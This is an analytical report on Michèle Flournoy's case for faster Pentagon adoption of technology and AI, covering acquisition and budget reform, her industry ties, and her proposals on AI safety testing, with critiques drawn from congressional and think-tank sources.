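# Michèle Flournoy on Pentagon AI adoption, acquisition reform and defense innovation

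## Who is Michèle Flournoy, and why does she say the Pentagon is too slow?

Michèle Flournoy is an American defense policy specialist who served as Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's principal adviser on strategy and war plans, from February 2009 to February 2012. For about a decade she has argued, in essays and in testimony to Congress, that the US Department of Defense finds new technology and builds trial versions of it well enough, but puts it into service too slowly and in too small numbers. (The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.)

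Outside government, she has worked in think tanks and consulting. She co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan Washington think tank, in January 2007, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. She was its president until 2009 and returned as chief executive in 2014. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy, with Antony Blinken, later Secretary of State. Press reports after the 2020 election named her as the likely next Secretary of Defense, but President Biden nominated Lloyd Austin instead, as The Intercept (2021) recounted.

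### Her commercial ties

WestExec's business is closely related to Flournoy's argument. She told The Intercept for its article *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* (2018) that the firm helps technology companies "trying to figure out how to sell" to the military, the intelligence agencies and the police. Its client list is confidential.

Other ties are public. Flournoy joined the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, in 2018, according to the company's biography of her, *Michèle Flournoy*. Jonathan Guyer, in a 2020 investigation for *The American Prospect*, put her board pay for 2019 at $192,474 in cash and shares. He also found that defense contractors gave CNAS at least $3.8 million while she was its chief executive. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Flournoy disclosed that she had advised Shield AI, which makes the drone described at the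 start of the essay, and was still advising Rhombus Power, whose software she credits with helping to warn US officials about missile movements.

These ties matter because much of what she proposes would send public money to the kind of companies WestExec advises, and outsiders cannot check which of them were clients. William Hartung, an arms control expert, told The Intercept that the "revolving door" between office and industry can distort policy. The watchdog group POGO, in *We Need Answers on Michèle Flournoy’s Clients*, wanted the names released before any Senate confirmation. Flournoy told Guyer that her policy views are "solely my own, no one else's" and that WestExec is careful about the work it accepts from defense firms. She gave the first reply in a dispute over arms sales to Saudi Arabia, not technology buying, and neither reply names the clients.

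None of this makes her wrong. She set out the core of her case in *Sustaining and Enhancing the US Military's Technology Edge* (2016), an article she wrote with the Air Force officer Robert Lyons a year before WestExec existed. But she was running a think tank with contractor donors at the time, so she wasn't a disinterested party then either.

### How a purchase normally happens

Her complaint concerns the steps a military service must complete before officials can sign a contract to produce a new system in quantity. The service first writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the system must do, and gets it approved. It then enters the purchase in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. The President sends Congress a budget request covering the next year of that plan, and Congress passes an appropriation that sets how much the department may spend and on what. A purchase with its own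 approved place in the multi-year plan is called a program of record. That status offers a supplier the prospect of orders year after year instead of a single trial.

Much of the delay comes from the budget calendar. An office that found a useful product in the spring of 2026 could at best have included it in the budget request that reaches Congress in early 2027. The money would become available that October, or later if Congress is late. Flournoy and Lyons put the lead time for a program of record at two years. Once the money arrives, it is also hard to shift to other uses because Congress ties most of it to named programs.

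In CNAS's *Sharpening the U.S. Military's Edge* (2020), Flournoy and her WestExec colleague Gabrielle Chefitz acknowledged that the requirements process, which often took years, had reduced cost, schedule and technical risk in some major weapons programs. But they objected that software and AI need repeated trial and correction, which a specification fixed in advance rules out. Reforms issued in November 2025 dissolved the old requirements process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The Cipher Brief identifies that process as the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. Congress still appropriates the money year by year.

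### Why she thinks speed matters

Flournoy wants the Pentagon to move faster because of China. Since the Gulf War of 1991, she says, the Chinese military has studied how American forces fight and bought weapons to exploit their weaknesses. Some are missiles that can hit ships, bases and supply lines from far away. Defense planners call these "anti-access/area denial" capabilities because they keep an opponent out of a region or make it deadly to operate there. Other weapons attack the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons. In a June 2021 webinar with the advisory firm Teneo, a partner of WestExec, she said that Chinese doctrine, as she reads it, envisions cyberattacks on the infrastructure around US bases and strikes on US satellites to keep American forces from reaching the region, so that China doesn't have to fight them directly.

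She also points to a change in where military technology comes from. Stealth aircraft and precision weapons grew out of defense programs, but the 2016 article argued that many of the next decisive advances would come from commercial companies, from Google and SpaceX to unknown start-ups, and that the Pentagon had not worked out how to use them. China's policy of "civil-military fusion" requires companies and researchers to share militarily useful advances with the armed forces. In *Recharging the National Security Innovation Base to Meet Emerging Threats*, Flournoy (2019) told a House task force that the United States needed an effective response soon.

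Her evidence that the balance is already tipping is thinner, and consists largely of war games that she cites second hand. She and Chefitz wrote in 2020 that if the Pentagon's "own reported wargames" are right, the planned force may well be insufficient to deter or defeat Chinese aggression, and the United States could lose its technological edge "within the decade". CNAS's *America's Military Risks Losing Its Edge* (2021), the opening of an essay she published in *Foreign Affairs*, states more firmly that the games "reportedly show" that current plans would leave the military unable to do either. War game results are sensitive to assumptions, and readers cannot examine the assumptions behind these. Two months after the essay, the host of the Teneo webinar asked her whether China could win a war over Taiwan that day. She expected China to make some initial gains, at tremendous cost, and then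 lose them. Her answer is compatible with the essay, which concerns the future force, but together they show that her alarm is about a trend. By her own timetable, her warning should have come true by around 2030.

### An "adoption problem"

The best-known sentence in her case is borrowed. "DoD does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem," Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told the House Armed Services Committee in his *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018). He was then chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and the board had used the same words that January in recommendations that Defense One's *Here’s How to Stop Squelching New Ideas* (2018) previewed. Flournoy and Chefitz took up the phrase in 2020 and credited Schmidt in a note. (Schmidt's philanthropy, Guyer reported that year, had hired WestExec.)

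Flournoy and Chefitz reached the conclusion differently from Schmidt. He drew on two years of visits to military sites and called the requirements process the single greatest barrier to rapid technological advancement. Writing for CNAS, they started from the number of Pentagon offices that scout for technology, which had grown since about 2015 into what they called an "alphabet soup". These offices were finding more and more promising prototypes, but the services weren't buying them at the same rate, so Flournoy and Chefitz concluded that the shortage was in demand.

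This is plausible, but a growing number of scouting offices shows only that the Pentagon was looking harder. Some prototypes fail to win a production contract because they are not good enough or nobody needs them. A count of prototypes that passed their trials and then stalled would help separate those from good products that the system wasted, but the 2020 report relies on examples instead.

The former officials who co-chair an Atlantic Council commission on defense innovation have since applied the phrase to the United States as a whole. Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Interim Report* (2023) lists Flournoy among the commissioners, but its recommendations are the commission's and may differ from her own.

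### Three hundred ships in 72 hours

Flournoy treats the next few years as a separate problem, because buying faster would not help much in that time. She told the House task force in 2019 that neither the United States nor its rivals were likely to start a war on purpose, but she worried that one could start through miscalculation. She thought the risk was greatest over the following ten years, while the United States still lacked the force it had announced it wanted. As an example, she asked what American naval and air forces would need to credibly threaten to sink 300 warships, submarines and merchant ships within 72 hours. A government that believed the threat would have to decide whether aggression was worth losing its fleet.

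She repeated the idea in a June 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, introduced in CNAS's *How to Prevent a War in Asia* (2020), and this time specified the target as all of China's military and merchant ships in the South China Sea. In the South China Morning Post's *A harder US line*, observers said this would be hard to achieve because it would require a huge reallocation of resources. Others disliked the aim itself. The Quincy Institute's *The China conundrum* (2020) described her proposal as dominance under the name of deterrence, and a host of the podcast Net Assessment (2020) wondered whether it relied too heavily on American power projection when allies could build their own area-denial weapons.

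The dispute affects how urgent her case is more than whether it is right. Someone who thinks the United States should not try to dominate the waters off China will see less urgency, but may still agree that the Pentagon buys software badly. Her near-term plan also doesn't depend much on acquisition reform. In 2019, for example, she suggested loading existing bombers with long-range anti-ship missiles and sending them on sea patrols.

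### What changed between 2016 and 2023

Several of her points have hardly changed in that time. In the 2016 article, Flournoy and Lyons already argued that Congress had given the Pentagon flexible legal powers to buy quickly, that officials seldom used them because they saw them as unfamiliar or risky, and that promising prototypes needed funding to move into regular programs. The article's tone was fairly hopeful. They listed ten actions for the next administration, including building on the efforts under way instead of starting again.

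At first, Flournoy was patient about acquisition reform. In her April 2017 testimony, *Michèle Flournoy before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2017), she asked Congress to give the new Secretary of Defense a year to carry out the reforms it had already passed. She focused on other ways to save money: smaller headquarters, fewer surplus bases, a reshaped civilian workforce and cheaper military health care.

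By October 2019, Flournoy had lost patience. She told the House task force that most acquisition officials were still not using the flexible powers at scale, and that small technology companies could not cross the "valley of death" between a successful prototype and a program of record. In the 2021 essay, she extended her criticism from acquisition to the whole institution, including training, overseas posture and talent management. She wrote that strategy had changed at the top while much of the Pentagon carried on with business as usual.

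Flournoy (2022), in *Testimony of Michèle A. Flournoy for the Senate Armed Services Committee*, gave the department more credit. She wrote that new leaders had taken important steps and that scouting and prototyping had improved, but that none of this had yet "meaningfully accelerated" adoption at scale. In 2019 she had described the interim period for shoring up deterrence as the next five to ten years, but by 2022 she wanted results in two to four.

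The 2022 statement also describes behavioral problems: a culture that punishes mistakes, leaders who move on every two or three years, and a department that too often fails to win support from Congress. A story she told at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Life Lessons Learned with Michèle Flournoy* suggests why she thinks behavior can change. As policy chief, she urged her staff of more than 600 to take two weeks of training a year and received two requests. She then ruled that no supervisor could earn the top performance rating unless at least 80 percent of the staff went. Hundreds of requests arrived within weeks. The story illustrates how incentives can change behavior, but she controlled the ratings in that office, and no Secretary of Defense has similar control over a congressional committee.

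Flournoy applies the same argument to artificial intelligence in an October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, her fullest recent statement found for this report. The essay predates the acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show what she thinks of them.

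## Why do successful prototypes stall, and what would she change?

In the 2020 CNAS report, Flournoy and Chefitz explain the valley of death mainly by what the Pentagon asks different officials to do. A small technology company usually comes in through a scouting office, which can pay for research or a prototype but generally can't fund production at scale. Program executive officers, who oversee groups of related purchases, control production contracts. The Pentagon rewards scouts for bringing in new companies and program executives for keeping cost and schedule stable, so buying from an unknown supplier is a risk for program executives even when its product is better.

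Program executives and their managers also rarely have the technical background to judge an unfamiliar approach, and they face many pressures to choose the incumbent supplier. Flournoy and Chefitz acknowledge exceptions but regard most as mavericks whom a very senior leader happens to protect. A success in one service doesn't spread easily to the others, which often never hear of it. When they do, contracting and cybersecurity rules can stop them from installing the same product on their own systems.

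They call weak demand perhaps the most important cause. Pentagon leaders haven't committed enough money to a few critical technologies, so the services have little reason to make room for them in their budgets. A prototype can do everything its users asked and still lose a place in the next budget plan to an established program. They cite the Air Force as an exception, since it had asked to move $3.2 billion within its multi-year plan to a new system for managing battles.

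### An AI company waits for fiscal 2021

The remaining cause is the wait for money. Flournoy and Chefitz describe an unnamed AI company that delivered a successful prototype in 2019. The customer needed it and was eager to continue, but told the company that production money could not come before the fiscal 2021 budget.

Suppose the company delivered in June 2019. Congress was already working on the fiscal 2020 request, so the customer's first real chance at funding was fiscal 2021, which began in October 2020. The money would arrive at least 16 months after delivery. Delivery dates between April and October 2019 give the 12 to 18 months that Flournoy and Chefitz cite.

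A hypothetical start-up with 20 employees, each costing $200,000 a year including benefits and taxes, would spend $4 million on staff during a 12-month wait and $6 million during an 18-month wait, plus rent and computing. A large contractor can move its engineers to another project in the meantime, but a start-up that sells only to the military has to raise the money or let people go. If the engineers who built the prototype leave, the Pentagon may no longer be able to buy what it tested.

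The wait can easily be longer. The White House sent its fiscal 2026 request between May 2 and June 26, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that the House released the final bill in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. Three extra months would cost the imaginary firm another $1 million.

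*Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024) describes a small firm that had developed a device to count the rounds a rifle fires. The firm joined a larger company's bid for the Army's new rifle, then waited two years for the Army to choose a winner. It survived, with $1 million in venture capital among its resources. Because the report collects successes, it can't show how many firms fail during such waits.

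### A fund to cover the gap

Flournoy's most direct answer is bridge funding, which would let a company keep developing its product, with advice from the people who would use it, until regular funding arrived. In 2019, she suggested that Congress authorize money for each service to award by competition. In the 2020 version, the Pentagon's research and engineering office would hold the fund and the services would compete for it.

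An Atlantic Council commission on which she sat reported that a lag of two to four years often followed a demonstration, even when senior commanders agreed that it had succeeded (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption*, 2023). The commission recommended a $250 million pilot fund for at most five products proven in military exercises, with the money assigned within 180 days of the exercise. Some of its members had a commercial interest in the outcome, since the commissioners included venture investors and a separate group of industry commissioners came from companies such as Palantir and Applied Intuition.

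Congress already had a similar fund, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), which began in fiscal 2022. According to the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions*, APFIT provides procurement money on average two years before the normal budget would, in awards of $10 million to $50 million, mostly to small firms and companies new to defense. Total awards passed $1 billion with the first round of fiscal 2026, the Department of War reported in *The War Department Announces First Round of FY 2026 APFIT Projects*, and $2 billion with the final round on July 14, 2026, according to MeriTalk. Congress has therefore done a good part of what she asked for.

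APFIT would still have suited her AI company poorly, because it pays only for finished products and she also wanted money for further development. Subscription software is hard to fund because the Pentagon treats it as an operating expense, and the first software-only awards came in that July 2026 round, according to GPS World's *DoD surpasses $2B in APFIT awards*.

The fund also runs on a yearly cycle. Government sponsors submit products in late spring or early summer, and the Pentagon chooses the winners in winter. A company that was ready in May might have an award within nine months, but one that was ready in August could miss the deadline and wait for the following year's selection, about as long as the AI company waited. The program may keep a small reserve for urgent cases. Because the selection favors products that a service already plans to keep buying, APFIT mostly speeds up planned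 purchases and does much less for a good product that no service plans to buy.

### Moving money between programs

An office without a bridge fund might take money from something less urgent, but Congress limits such reprogramming. Flournoy and Chefitz wanted Congress to raise the limits substantially. They also wanted each service to manage its emerging technologies as a portfolio, with a team that would review them together, drop the weak ones and move money to the strong ones. The team could do this only if Congress let money move within the portfolio.

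The commission made a more detailed proposal. It wanted five program executives to try the portfolio model and merge at least a fifth of their smallest budget lines, the separate items for which Congress provides money. For larger transfers, it wanted Congress to replace prior approval with 30 days' notice, during which congressional committees could still object. As an alternative, it suggested higher dollar limits.

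Congress has loosened the rules for moving money only slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a joint statement by House and Senate appropriators, requires officials to get prior approval before moving more than $15 million or 20 percent of a research or procurement line, whichever is less. The appropriators refused the Army's request for higher dollar limits and discouraged the services from asking again.

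| Dollar limit on transfers without prior approval | Research and development | Procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier norm, according to Lofgren and colleagues | $15 million | $40 million |
| Rule in early 2023 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Commission's alternative, 2023 | at least $40 million | at least $100 million |
| Army's request for fiscal 2026 | $25 million | $50 million |
| Rule for fiscal 2026 | $15 million | $15 million |

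The 20 percent limit matters more than the dollar limit for small programs because it is lower for any line under $75 million. Lofgren and colleagues counted more than 1,700 research and procurement lines in the fiscal 2023 request, nearly 700 of them under $20 million. Without prior approval, an office could move less than $4 million into or out of any of these smaller lines, about a year's pay for the imaginary firm. Raising the dollar limit alone would not change that amount. Merging small lines would help, and the appropriators approved all 13 mergers that the Army requested for fiscal 2026.

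New products face a further obstacle because the Pentagon lists starting a new program among the reasons a transfer needs prior approval. For some smaller new starts, a letter to Congress is enough. So higher limits would help a company whose product already has a budget line more than they would help a newcomer.

The appropriators have serious reasons for keeping control. Giving one office more money mid-year takes it from another program, and they warn that this creates uncertainty for programs and their suppliers. They also blame the Pentagon for part of the delay, since their staff often wait for the Pentagon to justify its requests. They saw no new "quantitative analysis" that supported changing the rules. Federal News Network reports that the Pentagon has tested more flexible budgets in several pilot projects but hasn't given lawmakers enough data to persuade them.

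Flournoy and Chefitz don't supply such data either. They recommend portfolio management as a private-sector best practice, but company managers don't share control of spending with a legislature.

In their final report, McNamara and colleagues wrote that Congress or the Pentagon had carried out six of the commission's ten recommendations "fully or in part" by November 2023. That count was generous, because many of the actions they listed were provisions in bills that Congress had not yet passed, and on reprogramming they cited little more than another commission's study of the options.

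### Prototypes without a requirement

Flournoy also wants Congress to buy small numbers of new systems before the services know exactly how they will use them. She described the situation to the House task force as a Catch-22, in which Congress wants more clarity before it pays for experimental systems, but the services need some of them to experiment with before they can make a clear case. According to the 2020 report, Congress at first declined to approve one of two large uncrewed ships that the Navy wanted for experiments, because the Navy had no settled concept or requirement for them. Appropriators later restored the second.

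She and Chefitz would also let the services start designing a product for manufacture without the approval a new program normally needs. Congress would cap the money, competition would continue, and the Pentagon would make no long-term commitment.

This seems one of her easier proposals to defend, since Congress can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. But it is more convincing for a dozen small drones than for a large ship, because even a prototype ship is a major purchase.

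### Powers that officials leave unused

Congress has been more willing to grant the Pentagon contracting powers than flexible funding. The best known of these powers is Other Transaction Authority, which lets officials sign contracts outside most standard procurement rules. McNamara and colleagues describe how US Northern Command, which defends North America, began using it in 2017 through the Defense Innovation Unit to get software that combines intelligence from many sources. The winning company could demonstrate its software on live data instead of writing a long proposal. Even so, it did not win a contract under a formal Air Force program, worth $61 million, until July 2023.

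Some observers think Congress has given the Pentagon enough authority. MITRE's *Flournoy* (2022), a blog post that quotes at length from her 2022 Senate statement, shares much of her diagnosis but replies that Congress had already granted "plenty of new authorities". It calls for the Senate to confirm Pentagon nominees, Congress to pass that year's overdue budget and officials to start using the powers they had. (This was the bloggers' own opinion, not that of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.) Eric Fanning, a former Secretary of the Army, said on a panel with Flournoy that the department always has more authorities available than it uses (Flournoy, Fanning and Shah, *Technology, Innovation, Procurement*, 2023).

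Flournoy has made the same complaint since 2016, but she blames the Pentagon for failing to train officials to use the powers or give them a reason to. She and Chefitz add that some officials choose a slower route that seems safer because they expect Congress to take the powers back and fear that their programs would then get stuck halfway. Flournoy and Chefitz think Congress should make clear that it will leave the powers in place.

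The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because contracting powers and funding are separate problems. Other Transaction Authority can get a contract signed faster, but it doesn't provide the money for it. The AI company in her example could have had a contract ready to sign in 2019 and still have waited until October 2020 for funding.

Flournoy would address the unused powers by creating a small corps of "product managers" who specialize in software and emerging technology, with their own training, performance measures and promotion path. She and Chefitz hoped these managers would become the "green berets" of software buying, after the Army's special forces. On the 2023 panel, she also proposed rewarding program executives who disrupt their own programs if that gets results sooner. This would deal directly with the conflict between scouts and program executives. But useful disruption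 is harder to measure than cost or schedule, and she didn't explain how the Pentagon would distinguish it from other disruption.

She also wants more technical recruits. In 2020, she and Chefitz put the average time to hire someone at 150 days and found a shortage of technical talent among civilians, active-duty troops and reservists alike. Flournoy had already proposed scholarships in return for government service and fellowships that would bring in mid-career technologists for a "tour of duty". The 2020 report also proposed technical career tracks for science graduates of the service academies and the Reserve Officer Training Corps, so that officers could win promotion without leaving technical work.

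The appropriators who refused the Army's request largely agree with Flournoy on staffing. The Senate Appropriations Committee statement warns that recent cuts to the acquisition workforce will hurt the Pentagon's efforts to move faster, and orders a workforce strategy within 180 days. It also calls replacing program managers every two to three years "perhaps the root cause" of failure in the acquisition system.

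### One aircraft carrier fewer

Large orders also need room in the budget, which bridge funds and better buyers don't create. Flournoy would make that room by having the services buy fewer legacy systems. She asks them to find the "knee in the curve" for every major program, the point at which buying one more ship or aircraft adds less than spending the same money to make the existing ones more effective and harder to destroy.

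Her example is an aircraft carrier. She asks whether the Navy would do better with a slightly smaller fleet if the money for one more carrier could instead buy electric weapons to defend ships, drones for surveillance, refueling and electronic warfare, and new longer-range weapons.

It's a good question, but she doesn't calculate the answer. Neither the testimony nor the 2020 report gives the price of the carrier or of the alternatives, and the answer also depends on how long a carrier would survive near China. She has since softened her position, saying on the 2023 panel that deterring China over the next five years was "not really about choosing between legacy systems" and new ones, but about combining them.

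Congress would also have to agree, and Fanning told the same panel that lawmakers make such trade-offs very hard. In the fiscal 2026 act, appropriators funded every F-35 fighter in the request and added $401.6 million to cover economic factors. That addition equals about a fifth of everything APFIT had awarded since 2022. Appropriators also added money for low-cost missiles from newer suppliers, so they weren't simply protecting old programs.

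Flournoy and Chefitz also wanted the Pentagon to spend more on research and development. In 2020, it requested $14.1 billion, about 2 percent of its budget, for science and technology, the early stages of research. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, recommended 3.4 percent, in line with the share of sales that high-tech industries spend on research. On those figures, meeting the recommendation would have taken roughly $10 billion more a year. System development and demonstration, the later stage that gets a prototype ready for production, had fallen to 15 percent of research and development contract obligations, against a historical average of 27 percent.

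The second shortfall has much more to do with the valley of death. Extra science funding would eventually produce more prototypes, but by their own diagnosis the services weren't buying enough of the ones they already had. The Atlantic Council commission emphasized production instead. It wanted to restore the average split between 1990 and 2019, when research and development received 39 percent of the combined total and procurement received 61 percent, and estimated that this would add more than $20 billion for procurement. If the problem is too little demand, procurement is the better place for the money.

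## Can the military adopt AI faster and still keep it safe?

A faster budget process would get AI tools to troops sooner, whether or not the tools were ready. Flournoy addresses this problem in her October 2023 essay *AI Is Already at War*, which she also submitted to Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI. She wants the Pentagon to speed up its use of what she calls "responsible AI", and she thinks strict safeguards would help it do so.

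The essay opens with a drill in which a special operations team tossed a small drone through the window of a mock safehouse. The drone flew itself from room to room and sent video to the commander's tablet. Before the soldiers went in, they knew which rooms were empty, where a family slept and where their target was.

Most of her other examples are less dramatic. Air Force planners can use AI to estimate how another squadron of F-35s would affect personnel, bases and aircraft availability. Maintenance software uses sensor data from ships and jets to predict when they will need work. Intelligence analysts used to watch thousands of hours of video to find a group of tanks or a mobile missile, but a trained model can now find them in seconds or minutes. Flournoy also credits AI with helping analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead.

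She expects more from teams of people and drones. A fighter pilot could send a swarm to confuse enemy radar, and a submarine commander could send undersea drones to hunt for mines. In a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home and in greater numbers. She thinks large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could partly make up for those advantages.

An AI system that misidentifies a vehicle could get a family killed, whereas a bad maintenance forecast might keep an aircraft on the ground for a day. Flournoy acknowledges the difference briefly, writing that the bar for safety "must remain very high" when AI plays a role in the use of force. Some of her other ideas would be hard to test. She suggests a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that would imitate Xi Jinping's decisions and answer questions such as when he would attack Taiwan. She wants it to cite its sources and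 not make things up. But it could do both and still be wrong about Xi, and analysts might not find out until a war started.

### Why she rejects a pause

Flournoy opposes the pause in AI development that some researchers had called for. She thinks a halt is impossible because the mathematics is widely available, the skills have spread, and curiosity and profit keep driving the work. She also thinks it would be a mistake, because China is working on the same military uses of AI and could end up with forces that operate too fast for the United States to match.

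Her first reason is weaker than it looks. Anyone can learn the mathematics, but training a large model also takes a lot of computing power, which she lists among the things developers need. Both reasons are stronger arguments against the United States stopping alone than against a temporary slowdown that China also accepted, a possibility she doesn't discuss.

Flournoy urges speed because, she argues, the first military to adopt AI at scale will gain a lasting lead. She compares this to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The first adopter would have better information and could decide and act before its opponent responded. Its networks would keep working under attack, and it could control swarms that overwhelm the other side.

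That is a reasonable account of how AI could help in a battle, but the comparison with Moore's law doesn't add much, because Flournoy offers no measure of military advantage comparable to a count of transistors. She also doesn't explain why a second adopter couldn't catch up by copying the first, even though she writes that China encourages the theft of Western technology.

A more modest version of her claim has better support. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites two scholars of military innovation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the speed of adoption depends on organizational change as well as money. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain an advantage by spreading a technology widely, which takes more than inventing it. As Steckler presents them, neither argument requires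 being first.

### Safety as a condition of speed

Flournoy writes that if an AI system causes a disaster on the battlefield, troops are unlikely to trust it afterwards, and lawmakers are likely to suspend or ban its use. Cutting a few months from testing could therefore delay adoption by years.

Flournoy describes several ways military AI could go wrong. A model could mistake civilians for a target. Planners could rely on a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, or use a model built for one situation in another without retesting it. An enemy could corrupt the data or trick a vision system into targeting a civilian vehicle.

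Some evidence supports the claim about troops. A defense official told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This is one anecdote, and nothing had gone wrong with the software. But it shows that an officer can leave a tool unused after the Pentagon has paid for it, and faster buying would not have changed the captain's mind.

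The Pentagon already had rules when Flournoy wrote. Its 2020 ethical principles called for careful judgment, less bias and systems that people can understand and audit. Other instructions required rigorous testing, clearly defined uses and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. She considered these a sound basis but thought the work of applying them was "still in its infancy", and she asked for more:

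- Vendors should tell the Pentagon where all their training data came from.
- Users and developers should fully understand how a model behaves.
- The Pentagon should expand its capacity for test and evaluation and spend more on AI safety and security research.
- It should say publicly what it will and will not use AI to do.
- It should consider making vendors meet strict data protection and cybersecurity standards.
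- The United States should seek talks on AI with China, as it did on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union, and agree on norms with its allies.

Taken literally, the second item would rule out her AI imitation of Xi, since even the developers of large language models don't fully understand how they produce an answer. The duties for vendors also conflict with her wish to make it easier for technology companies to sell to the Pentagon. A large contractor can hire a compliance team, but for a start-up with 20 employees each new standard is one more reason to sell to someone else. The standards may be worth that drawback, though she doesn't discuss the tradeoff.

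An agreement with China would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count Soviet missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a drone will wait for a human order, because a software update can quickly change that. Flournoy suggests using sanctions, legal action and, in extreme cases, military force against countries that break agreed norms, but she says little in the essay about how anyone would detect a violation.

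### Building Trust through Testing

Her most detailed work on testing is *Building Trust through Testing*, a report she wrote with Chefitz and Avril Haines, who later became Director of National Intelligence. WestExec published it in October 2020, three years before the essay. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy recommended a $540,000 contract to support the report's production and distribution, as part of its work on the future of AI.

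The authors presented the report at a webinar held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. According to the event's web page, *Building Trust Through Testing*, they argue that robust testing increases trust in machine-learning systems and so speeds up their deployment. Such systems need different tests partly because they are brittle. A model that recognizes tanks in desert photographs, for example, may fail in snow. Developers may also lack suitable data, and a model that works on its own may fail once engineers connect it to a larger system.

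CSET's summary of the event lists three main proposals. The Pentagon would invest with industry and universities in research on testing. It would set up a coordinating body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It would also match the tests to the risk, so software that forecasts maintenance, for example, would face lighter checks than software that picks out targets.

CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, a reprinted FedScoop article, describes the coordinating body as a team drawn from across the services that would report to the deputy secretary's office. The team would mostly do research on testing but would also assess particular models. Congress would give the Pentagon new budget authority to buy testing tools from private companies, because existing rules were too rigid.

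At the webinar, Flournoy also called for spending on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. "The adversary gets a vote," she said. Chefitz recommended using simulation and learning from accidents with self-driving cars. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory warned that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range.

Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that people in the department feared testing would become a bottleneck, a concern Flournoy shared. Whether testing speeds up adoption, as Flournoy claims, depends on the cause of the delay. Better tests should help if commanders are refusing to use a product because they don't trust it. But if the product is waiting because there are too few testers, more demanding tests will lengthen the wait unless the Pentagon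 also hires people and buys tools.

The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, shows how long this stage can take. According to Steckler, the Navy awarded the contract for the newer model in 2012, a year after an urgent request. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Flexible contracts and bridge funding would have done little to shorten the six years between first flight and clearance.

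Flournoy complained in a 2023 essay that few Pentagon employees understood AI well enough to test it. She wanted a digital corps modeled on the Army Medical Corps, a part-time digital reserve, and a digital service academy whose graduates would have to work for the government for at least five years.

Since then, the Pentagon has improved its guidance on testing AI but, contrary to what Flournoy asked for, reduced its capacity to do it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, covers many of the concerns in the WestExec paper, including unexpected behavior and whether users trust a system to the right degree. But in May 2025, Steckler reports, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its operational testing office, which oversees tests of whether typical troops can use a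 system under realistic combat conditions.

The military may be able to save time on testing without lowering its standards. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes counting validated results from development tests toward operational tests, so that testers don't have to start again. An independent reviewer would still need to check those results.

### An "AI-first" force goes to war

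In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force across the department. It predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade and asks the services to reinvent how they work instead of adding AI to existing routines. Flournoy had called for similar urgency, but Hegseth's Pentagon has also tried to remove barriers she would keep, most clearly in testing.

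The military's use of general-purpose AI is spreading. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had described early department-wide deployments of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, tuned for military use.

Steckler gives the fullest account of how far the US military has adopted AI. He drew on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defense technology companies and universities. Using autonomous drones as his case study, he sorted the obstacles to adoption into eight groups, from technical problems to human oversight. He concludes that AI use is growing but is far from transforming the military, and that most systems in use do narrow jobs such as sorting data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

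This is an informed practitioner's judgment, and he did not measure adoption across the department. Drones are, as he says, among the hardest cases, because they have to be manufactured and have to work in smoke, rain and jamming. Software can spread much faster, so his conclusion is more convincing for drones than for chatbots.

The war with Iran is the best test so far of Flournoy's faster decision cycle. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir, and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, on how much AI sped up the processing of targets:

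| Stage | Targets processed per day |
|---|---|
| Before computer vision | fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
| After the addition of Claude, Anthropic's language model | 5,000 |

Flournoy was right on the narrow point of speed, since AI made the targeting process much faster. But the forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, a small fraction of the highest rate in the table. If the official's figures are accurate, something other than processing speed limited the strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs or the number of targets worth hitting.

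Steckler also finds that the faster strikes brought no strategic success, and compares them to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously poor measure of progress. This is evidence that faster targeting doesn't win wars by itself. It is weaker evidence about a war with China, where both sides would try to act first and a few hours might decide whether a fleet survived.

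### Who checks the targets?

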